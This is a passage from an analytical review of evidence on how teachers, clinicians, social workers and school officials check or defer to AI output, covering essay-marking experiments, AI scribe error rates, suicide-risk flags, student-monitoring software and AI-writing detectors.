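Even without this inconsistency, the analysis couldn't establish cause. The experiment randomized which label a teacher saw, but not her opinion of the marker. A hurried teacher might both keep the five and give the marker a generous rating. And because the ratings came after the mark, a teacher who had kept the five might have rated the marker's ability highly to justify her decision. Goulas and colleagues call the evidence suggestive and propose varying the marker's apparent track record at random, which would be a much better test.

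### Which teachers deferred

The extra gap for harsh AI marks was 0.463 points among teachers younger than 51, 0.442 among those with a master's degree or doctorate, 0.533 among humanities teachers, and 0.486 among those who rated their technological skills highly. The extra gap was small and not statistically significant in the opposite groups.

It is safer to conclude that youth, education and confidence with technology gave no visible protection than that the keenest users of AI are the worst at overseeing it. The Monash article comes close to making the second claim, but a significant effect in one group and a non-significant one in another do not establish that the groups differ. Some of the confidence intervals overlap, including those for age, and Goulas and colleagues advise caution. The median self-rating for technological skill was also 4 out of 5, so the "low" group could include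 teachers who considered themselves quite skilled.

### From one exercise to ordinary marking

The list of correct answers removed the hard part of marking, which is both the experiment's main strength and its main limitation. An ambiguous essay can't explain why a teacher kept the five. The experiment therefore separates reluctance to override a mark from inability to see that it is wrong, although a teacher rushing through the survey might not have counted the answers. The median participant finished all 21 questions in 7.2 minutes, and no real student's mark depended on the result.

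A teacher with 30 essays has no such list. She might rely on the AI more because she is tired and the right mark is unclear, or less because reading an essay closely gives her an opinion of her own. The experiment can't show which is more common. It also included no correct suggestions, so a teacher who rejected every AI mark on principle would have appeared to be checking them carefully.

Teachers could realistically see harsh marks from an AI grader. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compared seven AI graders with teaching assistants on up to 56 student projects. All seven gave lower marks on average, by 6 to 48 points out of 100. Opus 5.5 marked about 41 points lower, even though its marks correlated fairly well with the teaching assistants' (0.74). The AI graders used a slightly different marking scheme and had no report from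 running the students' code, which may explain some of the gap.

Other systems mark too generously. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), an AI agent gave handwritten university exams 0.68 more marks on average than a human marker did, even though its total scores had a correlation of 0.97 with the human ones. A high correlation therefore doesn't rule out a consistent bias. The study advises against letting the agent replace the instructor for students close to a grade boundary.

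Workload is the other big difference from the Greek survey. Jisc, a British body that supports technology in education, tested AI marking tools at selected universities and colleges, with human oversight required. *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds*, in Times Higher Education, reports that the trial raised concerns that academics might merely scan students' work and let AI feedback influence them. The trial also found that the tools might not save time.

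### Right and wrong advice to tutors

Another experiment did include correct suggestions. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online panel to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Effective praise names something specific the student did and credits effort, whereas "good job" does neither. Two senior tutors and a learning scientist had set the reference answers.

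Participants judged 20 responses under each of five conditions. In one condition they had no AI, and in the other four they saw GPT-4's verdict, either alone or with written reasons, highlighted phrases or both. The researchers arranged for the AI to be right 80% of the time. The table shows the percentage of judgements that participants got wrong, split by whether the AI was right or wrong. The first row gives results for the condition without AI, in which participants didn't see its verdict.

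| Help | Tutors, AI wrong | Tutors, AI right | Panel, AI wrong | Panel, AI right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 25% | 54% | 22% |
| AI's verdict | 66% | 21% | 76% | 13% |
| Verdict with written reasons | 75% | 16% | 80% | 12% |

Tutors agreed with a wrong verdict 66% of the time, but they got 52% of such cases wrong without seeing it, so the verdict added about 14 percentage points. It also removed about 4.5 points of error where it was right. Since it was right four times as often as it was wrong, the gain and the loss almost cancelled out:

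change in accuracy = (0.8 × 4.5) − (0.2 × 14.4) ≈ 0.7 percentage points

The tutors went from 69.6% correct to 70.3%, while accepting every verdict would have given them 80%.

Written reasons made people agree with the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. The doctors in Madrid responded to visible suggestions in the same way. Tutors also took longer, about 10 seconds per judgement instead of 7. Neither type of explanation significantly improved accuracy. A short rationale under a proposed essay mark might persuade a teacher to accept the mark without helping her judge whether it is right.

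Panel members did better with AI than tutors because they followed its advice more. Chen and colleagues present this as experts under-relying on good advice. But the tutors were 22 years old on average and did no better than the panel when working alone, so their expertise at this task is doubtful. A teacher with twenty years' experience of marking might have better reasons to disagree with the AI.

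### Teaching assistants in real courses

Two field experiments gave AI suggestions to teaching assistants marking students' work. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026), 11 assistants on an American economics course commented on essays by 354 students. For a randomly chosen half of the students on each assignment, the assistants used a program that judged whether the essay met each item of the marking scheme, highlighted the relevant sentences and drafted a comment. The assistants had to add each comment themselves.

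The assistants kept 88.7% of the program's judgements and reversed 11.3%, so they were probably checking its work actively. But when an expert independently marked 60 of the essays, only 84.6% of the program's judgements matched the expert's. If the same rate held across all the essays, about 15 in every 100 judgements were wrong and the assistants changed 11. Even if every change corrected a real error, about a quarter of the errors remained. This estimate is rough because it depends on one expert's opinion and a small sample of essays.

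Lu and colleagues also cite the 88.7% figure as support for the AI's accuracy. This is partly circular, since the assistants could see the AI's judgement before settling on their own. The assistants said in interviews that they made up their minds first, but one also admitted to relying on the AI's strictness. If the AI wrongly approved something, the assistant said, "I might skip over something," which would be an omission error. Like the Greek teachers, these assistants were more comfortable with a strict AI than a lenient one, though for a sensible reason, since checking a flagged problem is easier than finding an unflagged one.

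Reversals of the AI's decisions fell from nearly five per first draft on the first assignment to fewer than one on the second. The researchers attribute the drop to a clearer marking scheme, which made the AI more accurate. Growing complacency would also reduce reversals, so the logs alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Students whose assistants had AI help scored about five percentage points higher on their revisions. However, the researchers scored the revisions with the same kind of AI pipeline that had produced the suggestions, so some of the gain may reflect how that kind of pipeline applies the marking scheme. The two groups did not differ significantly on a later test, which people marked without knowing which feedback each student had received. Assistants said the program saved them time, but they spent about as long on each essay with it as without it.

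In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues (2026) studied 11 assistants in a machine-learning course at an American university. The assistants marked each answer first. For a random selection of answers, the software then showed them an AI-drafted comment, which they could use, edit or ignore. Comments were optional, and the drafts raised the share of answers that received a comment by 10.8 percentage points. Students found comments written with the drafts about as useful as those written without AI.

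Neither of those outcomes shows whether assistants caught mistakes in the drafts. Marking first is still useful, because an AI draft can't anchor a mark that the assistant has already given. Some assistants also used the drafts as a second opinion on their own interpretation of a student's answer.

*Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024) describes an experiment that used a similar order for marking essays. Ten trainee teachers and five experienced ones marked 50 English essays alone, then saw an AI's score, confidence and explanation and could revise their marks. The recorded first marks can be used to calculate the weight of advice, which wasn't possible in the Greek experiment.

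### A small literature

There are few experiments on educators compared with the 45 studies of clinicians that Jackson and colleagues reviewed. Goulas and colleagues describe their experiment as the first experimental evidence on whether experts can oversee and correct algorithmic input, and it is the only large one covered here with practising schoolteachers. The others used tutors, trainees or groups of 11 teaching assistants. Smaller pilots provide more opinions about AI than evidence of whether participants check its output. In *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work*, for example, 19 teachers valued an AI platform's quick comments but distrusted its scores.

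None of these experiments covered teachers given a faulty special-education plan, deans asked to act on a cheating flag, or decisions about which class or programme a child should enter. Such decisions can affect a student for longer than one essay mark, and they rarely have a list of correct answers.

Two registered trials could fill some of the gaps in the evidence on marking, but neither registration lists any results. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) planned to recruit about 1,500 teachers for *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*. Some would mark without AI, some would see a mark suggested by AI, and some would see the same mark with a short rationale. Because some suggestions would be right and others wrong, the trial could separate anchoring from ordinary disagreement about marks and show whether a rationale helps teachers tell right suggestions from wrong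 ones.

The larger trial, *Teacher Biases and AI* (2026) by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, planned to have 3,000 teachers mark real handwritten work labelled with randomly assigned student names. A third of the teachers would have no AI, a third would have an ordinary chatbot, and a third would have an assistant designed to be either fair or harsh. Comparing the harsh assistant with no AI would show how much it lowers a student's mark. The Greek comparison between an AI and a colleague could not measure this.

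## Field evidence from clinics and social care

Experiments with planted errors can show whether professionals catch a mistake, but the researchers decide how many mistakes there are, and participants know they are being studied. Data from working clinics and social work teams can show how often real software makes mistakes, how long busy staff spend checking its output and what happens to patients afterwards. But nobody in a clinic marks the errors in advance, so errors that clinicians overlook usually go uncounted.

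### How a recording becomes a note

Much of the field evidence concerns AI scribes. Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* reports that 85 British councils use one of them, Magic Notes, to record meetings and draft summaries. In a typical scribe, speech-recognition software transcribes the recording and labels the speakers. A language model then selects what seems relevant and writes it up under headings such as symptoms, risk and plan, and the professional edits and signs the draft.

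AI scribes can copy errors from the recording into their notes. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* describes a test of two scribes on simulated medical visits in which interpreters made 20 mistakes. One scribe copied 11 of them and the other copied 12. Mistakes in interpreting the patient's words nearly always ended up in the notes (8 of 10 with one scribe, all 10 with the other), presumably because the recording contained no other version of those words in the language of the note.

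Speech recognition also introduces errors. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account from a Dutch-speaking clinic, reports that the software transcribed pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, as the Dutch for "plant care" and the heart drug nebivolol as "patient reports no fun". A cardiologist would notice that the second phrase is absurd, but in a psychiatric note it would pass for a symptom of depression.

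The software can also produce words that nobody said. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition system, and found invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of its transcripts. More than a third of these inventions were harmful, for example because they added violence. Inventions were more frequent when recordings contained long pauses, which are common in therapy and in the speech of people with aphasia, a language disorder. Whisper has changed since then, and many scribes use other software, so the 1% figure is not a current error rate.

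When drafting, a language model can attribute a statement to the wrong person. After a patient in the Dutch-speaking clinic described their cancer treatment, the draft included the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy", as if the cardiologist had recommended it. The model can also change how certain a statement sounds. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, a scribe correctly summarized an exchange about hearing voices as "denied auditory hallucinations". The same wording would be an overstatement if the patient had said "not really" and looked away.

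In the same study, a scribe described a patient's mood as "euphoric" when it wasn't. *Beyond human ears*, a commentary on the risks of scribes, points out that they work from sound alone and can't record body language. Psychiatrists routinely write down how a patient looks and behaves, so a scribe that fills in that part of the note has to guess from the patient's words.

### How often scribes make mistakes

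The government of Ontario had scribes tested before approving them for doctors, therapists and other health professionals. Each company received the same two recordings of simulated appointments and sent back the notes its software had produced, which medical professionals then assessed. Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) gives the results for the 20 scribes that won approval:

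| Problem in the notes | Scribes affected, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Invented information or treatment suggestions | 9 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one prescribed | 12 |
| Missed key mental health details in at least one appointment | 17 |
| Missed mental health details in both appointments | 6 |

One invented detail was that the patient had anxiety, which nobody had mentioned in the recording. Others were therapy referrals and blood test orders.

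These figures count the scribes that made at least one mistake, so one mistake counts the same as ten. They also date from before April 2025, when the purchasing arrangement began, and newer versions may do better. On the other hand, the companies produced the notes without the assessors watching. They signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result.

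Accuracy made up only 4% of the score used to decide which AI scribes to approve, compared with 30% for a business presence in Ontario. Accuracy had no minimum mark, so a company could have scored zero for it and still qualified. This kind of official approval therefore doesn't show a therapist that a scribe's notes are right.

Error rates per sentence look much better. The psychiatric study cites research in which clinicians examined nearly 13,000 sentences and found invention in about 1.5% of cases and omission in 3.5%. But a note contains many sentences. If inventions occur at random, the chance that a 20-sentence note contains at least one is:

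1 − (1 − 0.015)^20 ≈ 0.26

A therapist who writes 25 such notes a week would have to find seven or eight invented sentences, spread over six or seven notes. If inventions cluster in a few bad recordings, fewer notes would contain any, but those notes would have more of them. The 1.5% figure may not apply to other scribes, because studies define inventions differently. *Beyond human ears* explains that some count only false facts, while others include inconsistencies and omissions.

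Omissions appear in nearly every comparison. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six scribes for primary care and found that all six omitted information. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians reported that invented details and omissions were infrequent, but they were auditing their own notes and may have overlooked the same errors they had missed the first time.

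### How much people change before they sign

Edit logs record how much of a draft clinicians change before they sign it. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words in 960 AI-drafted notes and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. Habits varied widely, with one physician changing an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%.

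A physician may leave an AI-drafted note unedited because it needed no changes or because they didn't read it. Heavy editing doesn't make a note safer if the edits are cosmetic. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians explained that they often shortened wordy drafts and replaced informal language with medical terms. If a draft wrongly says "client has stopped medication," a therapist could change "stopped" to "discontinued" without correcting the error.

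In the 248 notes covered by *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors added a median of 50 words and deleted a median of 0. The scribe may have left out far more than it invented, or the doctors may have added findings they had never spoken aloud. They may also have found it easier to remember something they wanted in the note than to notice a plausible but false sentence. Finding out would require comparing the notes with the recordings.

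For social work, the best evidence comes from 39 interviews by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. Most were with social workers in England and Scotland who had used AI transcription tools. The institute's researcher Oliver Bruff presented the findings in February 2026 at the CELCIS webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* Some interviewees went through each draft line by line and saved no time. Others spent two minutes looking for glaring errors before pasting the text into the council's system. In *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026), the institute's associate director says the longest checks took hours.

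None of the social workers reported AI errors in their own records, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in colleagues' records. The institute may have happened to interview the more careful social workers. It is at least as likely that people notice other people's errors more easily than their own, and that some colleagues would have reported similar errors in the interviewees' records.

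Managers don't always check for accuracy either. At the same webinar, Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, said that his staff must edit every AI-drafted note. He also asks first-line managers to make sure that records are personal to the family and don't look as though AI wrote them. This is sensible because a child may read the record as an adult, but a manager who wasn't at the meeting can approve a note that meets this standard and is still inaccurate.

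Therapists face the same time pressure. Kym Tolson, a therapist interviewed in NPR's *Therapists are using AI to take notes*, spends about two minutes per client on notes that used to take her 15 to 20. She says her software sometimes invents things and that clinicians have to "double- and triple-check". Two minutes is enough to read a note carefully but not to compare it with a transcript. A 50-minute session at 130 words a minute produces about 6,500 words, which would take around 26 minutes to read.

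Tolson does have her own memory of the session as evidence. A therapist who checks the draft against her memory straight after the session is verifying it, and for a striking claim that may be enough. Memory is less reliable for a detail she barely noticed, or at the end of a day with eight clients. The recording may also be gone by then. Berries, which sells scribes to therapists, told NPR that it deletes the audio immediately and keeps only the transcript.

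Clients seem to assume that someone checks the AI's output. Jed Meers of the University of York described a survey experiment in which English carers read about an assessment of someone's care needs. They rated the process lower on almost every measure of fairness when the description did not mention that a social worker had checked the AI summary. When it did mention a check, they rated the process about as highly as one with handwritten notes, and higher on some measures, such as transparency.

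This evidence does not show that AI notes are worse than the notes they replace. Parker suggests that they may be as good as or better than those an overworked social worker writes, and none of these studies measured how many errors tired people make when they write up a visit from memory two days later.

### A suicidal thought that nobody mentioned

A social worker in the Ada Lovelace study found that her tool's summary recorded suicidal ideation. According to Social Work Today, the client had never mentioned suicidal thoughts or plans. The social worker deleted the passage before it reached the council's system, so it did no harm. The following hypothetical account describes what could have happened if she had only skimmed the draft.

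For a day or two, the social worker could still correct the note from memory. A month later, she would probably trust the note over her own memory, since people write notes in case they forget.

A colleague then reads the file before a home visit and asks the mother about her suicidal thoughts. She truthfully says she has never had any. Her answer is the best remaining chance to correct the record. But parents sometimes hide such thoughts from people who could remove their children, so the colleague, having read the false entry, may mistake her denial for concealment and leave the entry in place.

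The colleague's manager raises the family's risk level and refers the mother to a mental health team. A nurse there gives her an earlier appointment than she needs, so someone else waits longer. If the case goes to court, a report on the children's safety may state that the mother has a history of suicidal thoughts and denies it. Everyone after the first social worker has acted reasonably on the information in the file.

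Bruff said it is unclear how much weight a court should give such records, or who would be accountable for a wrong decision based on one. BASW's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports the institute's warning that social workers themselves could face professional or legal consequences.

It may be more dangerous for a scribe to leave out suicidal thoughts that a client mentioned than to invent them, because nothing in the file would prompt the colleague, the manager or the nurse to ask about them. The Ontario results suggest that scribes omit mental health details more often than they invent them.

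Some distortions can be seen only by comparing many summaries. Social Work Today mentions a study of AI summaries of long-term care records, in which summaries from some models consistently understated women's needs. Words such as "disabled" and "complex" were much more likely to appear in summaries about men. A social worker who checked one woman's summary against her file could find nothing wrong, because every sentence in it could be true.

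### How often language models misdiagnose

Researchers at the University of California San Francisco (UCSF) found that the language models they tested on psychiatric diagnosis suggested too many disorders, Dolan (2026) reports in *AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions*. The researchers used 93 vignettes from a published casebook for the American diagnostic manual. They refined their instructions to the models on some of the vignettes and tested the models on the rest.

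The best model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024. When the researchers gave it a case and asked for the most likely diagnoses, it found about 77% of the correct ones, but only about 40% of its suggestions were right. They then had the models answer a series of yes-or-no questions from a professional handbook, such as whether a symptom had lasted long enough, and derived the diagnosis from the answers. With this method, GPT-4o found fewer of the correct diagnoses (about 71%), but more of its suggestions were right (about 65%).

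The trade-off is easier to see in whole numbers. For every 100 correct diagnoses in a set of cases, those percentages imply:

| Method | Correct diagnoses found | Wrong diagnoses suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 77 | about 115 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 71 | about 38 |

The structured questions removed about 77 wrong diagnoses, but also 6 right ones. That would help a psychiatrist deciding what to treat, but perhaps not one who wants a list of possibilities to rule out. Some of the "wrong" suggestions may also have been reasonable alternatives, since the researchers had asked for the most likely diagnoses, in the plural. Karthik Sarma, who led the study, expects much worse performance with real patients, because the writer of a vignette has already collected and selected the facts.

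In a different test, language models looked better than clinicians. Wislocki, Sami and colleagues, in *Comparing Generative Artificial Intelligence and Mental Health Professionals for Clinical Decision-Making*, studied a mistake that professionals often make, diagnosing post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) because a patient has experienced trauma, even when the symptoms suggest another disorder. In their two vignettes, one patient had obsessive-compulsive disorder and the other a substance use disorder. In some versions, the patient had also experienced a car accident or sexual assault, but only after the symptoms began.

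In January 2025 the researchers repeatedly gave these cases to four models. ChatGPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet chose the correct main diagnosis every time, but Llama 3 chose PTSD in 37.5% of its answers to the obsessive-compulsive case. Overall, the models were less biased than the 232 mental health professionals who had answered the same questions in an earlier study.

But the models also rated how likely each disorder was on a scale from 1 to 7. When the patient had experienced a sexual assault, their average ratings for PTSD rose from about 1 to between 5 and 6, even though the vignettes did not support that diagnosis. This may help reconcile the two studies, because a model can rank the right disorder first and still rate several others as likely. It then does well when it has to choose one diagnosis but over-diagnoses when it can list any number. A psychiatrist could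 reasonably give the first diagnosis more weight than the rest, and ask the patient about the symptoms that each of the others requires.

These models are all several generations old, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes of both kinds. The many repeated tests covered only two cases, and neither study had a clinician read the model's answer before deciding.

### Suicide-risk flags in use

The US Department of Veterans Affairs has used a suicide-risk model since 2017 in a programme called REACH VET. Every month the model identifies the 0.1% of patients at each facility with the highest predicted risk. A clinician then reviews each patient's care and contacts the patient.

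Because suicide is so rare, almost none of the people flagged in this way will die by suicide. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019), a review of such models, found that most had a positive predictive value of 1% or less for deaths.

In a 2021 study in JAMA Network Open, McCarthy and colleagues evaluated REACH VET by comparing flagged veterans with similar patients from before the programme began, allowing for trends among patients whose scores fell below the cut-off. Flagged veterans attended more outpatient appointments, received more safety plans (written steps to follow in a crisis) and had fewer recorded suicide attempts. They found no difference in deaths by suicide, which are so rare that a real effect would be hard to detect.

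These results suggest that clinicians used the flags sensibly, as a reason to offer more care. A vignette study could not have shown this, because it has no real patients whose suicide attempts can be tracked over the following six months. However, the evaluation wasn't randomised, and it doesn't show how carefully clinicians compared each flag with the patient's history.

In other clinics, doctors have mostly ignored such flags rather than blindly followed them. Walsh and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where a model flagged some patients for a suicide-risk screening. Doctors decided to screen the patient 42% of the time when the flag interrupted their work, and 4% of the time when it appeared only in the patient's electronic chart.

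A list as short as REACH VET's also creates a risk of omission errors. The program flags only one patient in a thousand, so even if flagged veterans were 50 times as likely to die by suicide as the average patient, they would account for only about 5% of the deaths. A nurse who sees that a patient has not been flagged therefore learns very little about whether he is safe.

### Doctors who read a chatbot's report

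The best field evidence against automation bias comes from *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two Chinese hospitals between February and April 2025. Two-thirds of the patients first talked to a chatbot based on a small version of GPT-4. It asked about their symptoms and wrote a report for the specialist, with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. For the other patients, the specialist saw only age and sex.

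To test whether the specialists were simply adopting the chatbot's assessments, the researchers used a sample of 876 notes to train software to distinguish the notes of patients who had used the chatbot from those of patients who hadn't. The software scored 0.57 on F1, which combines the share of chatbot patients' notes it found with the share of its identifications that were correct. About two-thirds of the notes came from chatbot patients, so a coin toss would also score about 0.57.

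Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt AI content. It is good evidence that they did not copy it wholesale, but the researchers had specialists view the report on the patient's phone in order to prevent copying. An AI scribe, by contrast, puts its text straight into the draft note, where accepting it takes no effort.

The test could also miss subtler influence. If the chatbot had led specialists to a wrong diagnosis in 3% of cases, the notes as a whole would have looked much the same. The researchers also found no significant difference between the groups in the number of diagnoses, tests and treatments, but the number of diagnoses stays the same when a doctor replaces the right one with the chatbot's wrong one.

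Specialists paid attention to the reports. Of the 72 who found the chatbot useful for decisions, 63 named its diagnostic suggestions among its most valuable features. Its diagnoses agreed with the specialists' in 66.7% of the cases examined and conflicted in fewer than 6%. In the rest, the specialist had recorded no diagnosis to compare. Where both gave a diagnosis, they agreed more than 90% of the time. Without a group in which the chatbot wrote a report that the specialist never saw, as in the Madrid experiment, it is impossible to tell how often they would have agreed anyway.

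Consultations were 28.7% shorter (3.14 minutes instead of 4.41) for patients who had used the chatbot on their own. The specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each report. They may have saved time by not repeating questions the chatbot had already asked, as intended, or by skipping questions that would have exposed a mistake. Researchers could settle this with a vignette experiment in which they plant a wrong diagnosis in the report and count how many doctors repeat it, though this could not show how doctors behave with a full waiting room and four minutes per patient.

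The trial excluded people with psychological disorders, so it provides no direct evidence about psychiatry. A psychiatrist also depends more on the conversation. If a chatbot has already asked about suicidal thoughts and the patient typed "no", a psychiatrist who doesn't ask again loses the chance to notice a hesitation.

### Loss of skill

Professionals who rely on AI for long enough may become worse at working without it, which would also make them worse at checking it. The main evidence comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland. Doctors there had begun to use software that highlights possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations carried out without the software, doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time before it was introduced and 22.4% of the time afterwards.

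van Zyl calls this a 6% decline in diagnostic accuracy. It is a fall of 6 percentage points, or about a fifth of the original detection rate, and it concerns detection only. Sánchez classes the finding as a signal and not as a demonstrated effect, because it rests on one before-and-after study. The patients examined later may have had fewer adenomas, or doctors may have had less time for each examination. A group of doctors who never received the software would have helped to rule out such explanations.

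The fall is still worrying, because the doctors were doing the same task in the same way as before. In a separate randomised trial, doctors using the software found adenomas in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% for doctors without it. A hospital could therefore accept some loss of skill if the software were always available, but the loss would matter when the software broke down or failed to highlight something.

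Van Zyl's commentary applies the colonoscopy result to psychologists by analogy and cites no comparable study of mental health professionals. It does cite an experiment in which people who had written essays with a language model did worse when they later wrote without one, and a survey of 666 people in which frequent AI users scored lower on critical thinking. Neither study involved clinicians at work, and the survey result could arise because people who think less critically may use AI more.

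The analogy with colonoscopy is also loose. Finding an adenoma is a visual search that a doctor repeats many times a day, whereas a therapist who uses a scribe still conducts the session and only stops writing the notes. Van Zyl is concerned that lightly editing a draft may not help therapists reflect on and remember what a client said the way writing the note does. This is plausible, but some social workers in the Ada Lovelace interviews said they listened better because they were no longer taking notes.

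A clinic could test both ideas by asking therapists to write some notes without the scribe before they start using it and again a year later. Someone who doesn't know the dates could then compare the notes with recordings of the sessions. Colleagues who never adopted the scribe could write notes at the same two times, as the comparison group that the colonoscopy study lacked.

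## Field evidence from schools and universities

American schools also get alerts about suicide and violence, but the person who acts on them is often a principal or a police officer. A false alarm can therefore do more harm in a school than in a clinic. The student may be suspended or jailed overnight, whereas a veteran whom REACH VET flags unnecessarily is offered more care.

### Software that scans students' accounts

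School districts have adopted monitoring software partly because they lack money and staff. RAND's *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* (2024) explains that products such as Bark, Gaggle, GoGuardian and Securly run in the background of school-issued devices and accounts, flagging signs of self-harm. Gaggle can read a student's emails, documents, calendar entries and links to websites, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures.

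Axios' *Schools turn to AI to monitor students' mental health* (2018) reported that GoGuardian's first system for detecting self-harm looked for keywords and produced thousands of irrelevant alerts. The company was then adding AI to fix this. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, cites school records showing that monitoring software flagged students for visiting pages with the text of Genesis or *Romeo and Juliet*.

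Gaggle says its own trained staff remove false alerts before they reach a school, although a lawsuit in Lawrence, Kansas, alleges that outside contractors do this work. A school official is then supposed to judge the remaining alerts. Companies don't publish their false-alert rates, so outsiders can't tell how many false alerts the first review removes.

The best public figures come from Lawrence, where the Associated Press obtained the school district's data through a records request. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that Gaggle sent the district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 set off by homework. If Gaggle's staff screened these alerts as the company describes, they passed all the non-issues on to the district.

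The positive predictive value in Lawrence was therefore a little over a third. That is much higher than the 7% in the earlier calculation about students at risk of serious self-harm, but in Lawrence an alert could count as real even if nobody was in danger. The data also don't show how many students were in danger but wrote nothing about it on a school account.

The number of alerts varies widely between districts. *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, a Seattle Times and Associated Press investigation republished by Value the Markets, reports that Gaggle alerts in Vancouver, Washington, concerned nearly 2,200 students, about a tenth of the enrolment, in the year to October 2024. In Polk County, Florida, which has more than 100,000 students, the school safety programme received nearly 500 alerts in four years, or roughly one a year for every 1,000 students. Vancouver's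 students can't be troubled enough to explain that difference, but the Polk programme may have received only the most serious alerts. A false-alert rate from one district is therefore a poor guide to the rate in another.

The Polk alerts led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations under the Baker Act, a Florida law that lets the authorities compel a mental health evaluation of someone who may be a danger to themselves or others. A lawyer from the Southern Poverty Law Center told the Associated Press that many children remember the experience as traumatic. Without the examiners' findings, nobody can tell how many of the hospitalisations provided urgent help and how many were unnecessary.

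School officials in Lawrence say the technology has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If even a few of those students would otherwise have died, hundreds of false alerts might be acceptable, provided each one led only to a short conversation. A counsellor in Vancouver said that even minor alerts gave her a chance to meet students she didn't know. But it is unclear from the officials' count how many of the endangered students a friend or teacher would have noticed anyway. RAND's full report, *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2024), says there is limited understanding of how such programmes work. According to K-12 Dive, some of RAND's interviewees were worried about the lack of research on accuracy.

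### When an alert becomes an accusation

In August 2023, friends of a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee teased her about her tan by calling her Mexican. When one of them asked about her plans, she wrote "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's" in a chat linked to her school email. Gaggle detected the message, and police arrested her that morning. Her parents' lawsuit says that officers interrogated and strip-searched her and didn't let her parents talk to her until the next day. A court then confined her to her home for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and required her to have a psychological evaluation.

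Someone needed to read the messages before the quotation and talk to the girl. Confirming the quotation would not have helped her, because she had written those words. Tennessee law requires schools to report every threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which discouraged delay. Gaggle's chief executive said the product is meant to find early warning signs so that schools can step in before the police are needed, and that this school had not used it that way.

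In another case, a school punished a student over an alert even after hearing good evidence against it. A boy at Marana High School in Arizona was at home before school, drafting an email to a teacher about a bad grade. He typed a joke about shooting up the school unless he got a better grade, read it aloud to his mother in a silly voice and deleted it. EFF, a digital-rights group that supports the family in court, says the principal phoned within the hour with a screenshot from Gaggle. The school suspended the boy even though his mother explained what had happened and he had no disciplinary record.

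The district argues that anything a student writes on a school laptop or account counts as on-campus speech. The family's lawsuit was still undecided in September 2026, according to *Public Schools' Eye of Sauron* (Dunn, 2026), an opinion column critical of the district.

In Lawrence, the Gaggle software flagged pictures from a photography class as nudity and deleted them from the students' Google Drives, removing evidence the students needed to clear themselves. Dunn says the people in the pictures were fully clothed. Students with copies on their own devices could prove this, but a student without a backup would have had only her word. The district later adjusted the software's settings to reduce false alerts.

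Such cases show that failures can happen and how they came about, but not how common they are, because reporters and lawyers look for the worst outcomes. Successes are also hard to count, since a school that reaches a suicidal student in time can't easily publicise it without exposing the student. Estimating how often either occurs would require a record of every alert and what followed.

Such records can be hard to get. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas's *Memorandum and Order* (2025) names nine current and former students who sued over the monitoring in Lawrence. In April 2026 the judge ordered the school district to answer public-records requests it had left unfulfilled since October, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs*. She later ordered it to pay about $113,000 in legal fees and costs, the Lawrence Journal-World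 reports in *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees*. She dismissed the claims against individual officials but let those against the school district continue, even though it had replaced Gaggle with a similar product.

### Detectors as proof of cheating

An AI-writing detector uses patterns in a text's wording to estimate whether a language model wrote it. Turnitin, whose plagiarism software many universities already used, released one in April 2023. Staff see a percentage and a report highlighting suspect passages, but students could not see the percentage, according to a notice to staff from Australian Catholic University (2023).

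A dean can check a plagiarism report by comparing the essay with the source listed in it. A report from an AI-writing detector lists no source, so the dean needs other evidence, such as the student's drafts. Rereading the highlighted passages helps little, because competent human prose and machine prose can look the same.

At launch, Turnitin said that its detector wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of human-written documents. Even at that rate, a university would accuse some honest students. Suppose that students submit 10,000 essays, of which AI wrote 1,000, and that the detector catches 800 of those. The number of honest essays it flags depends on its false-positive rate, the share of human-written essays that it mistakes for AI:

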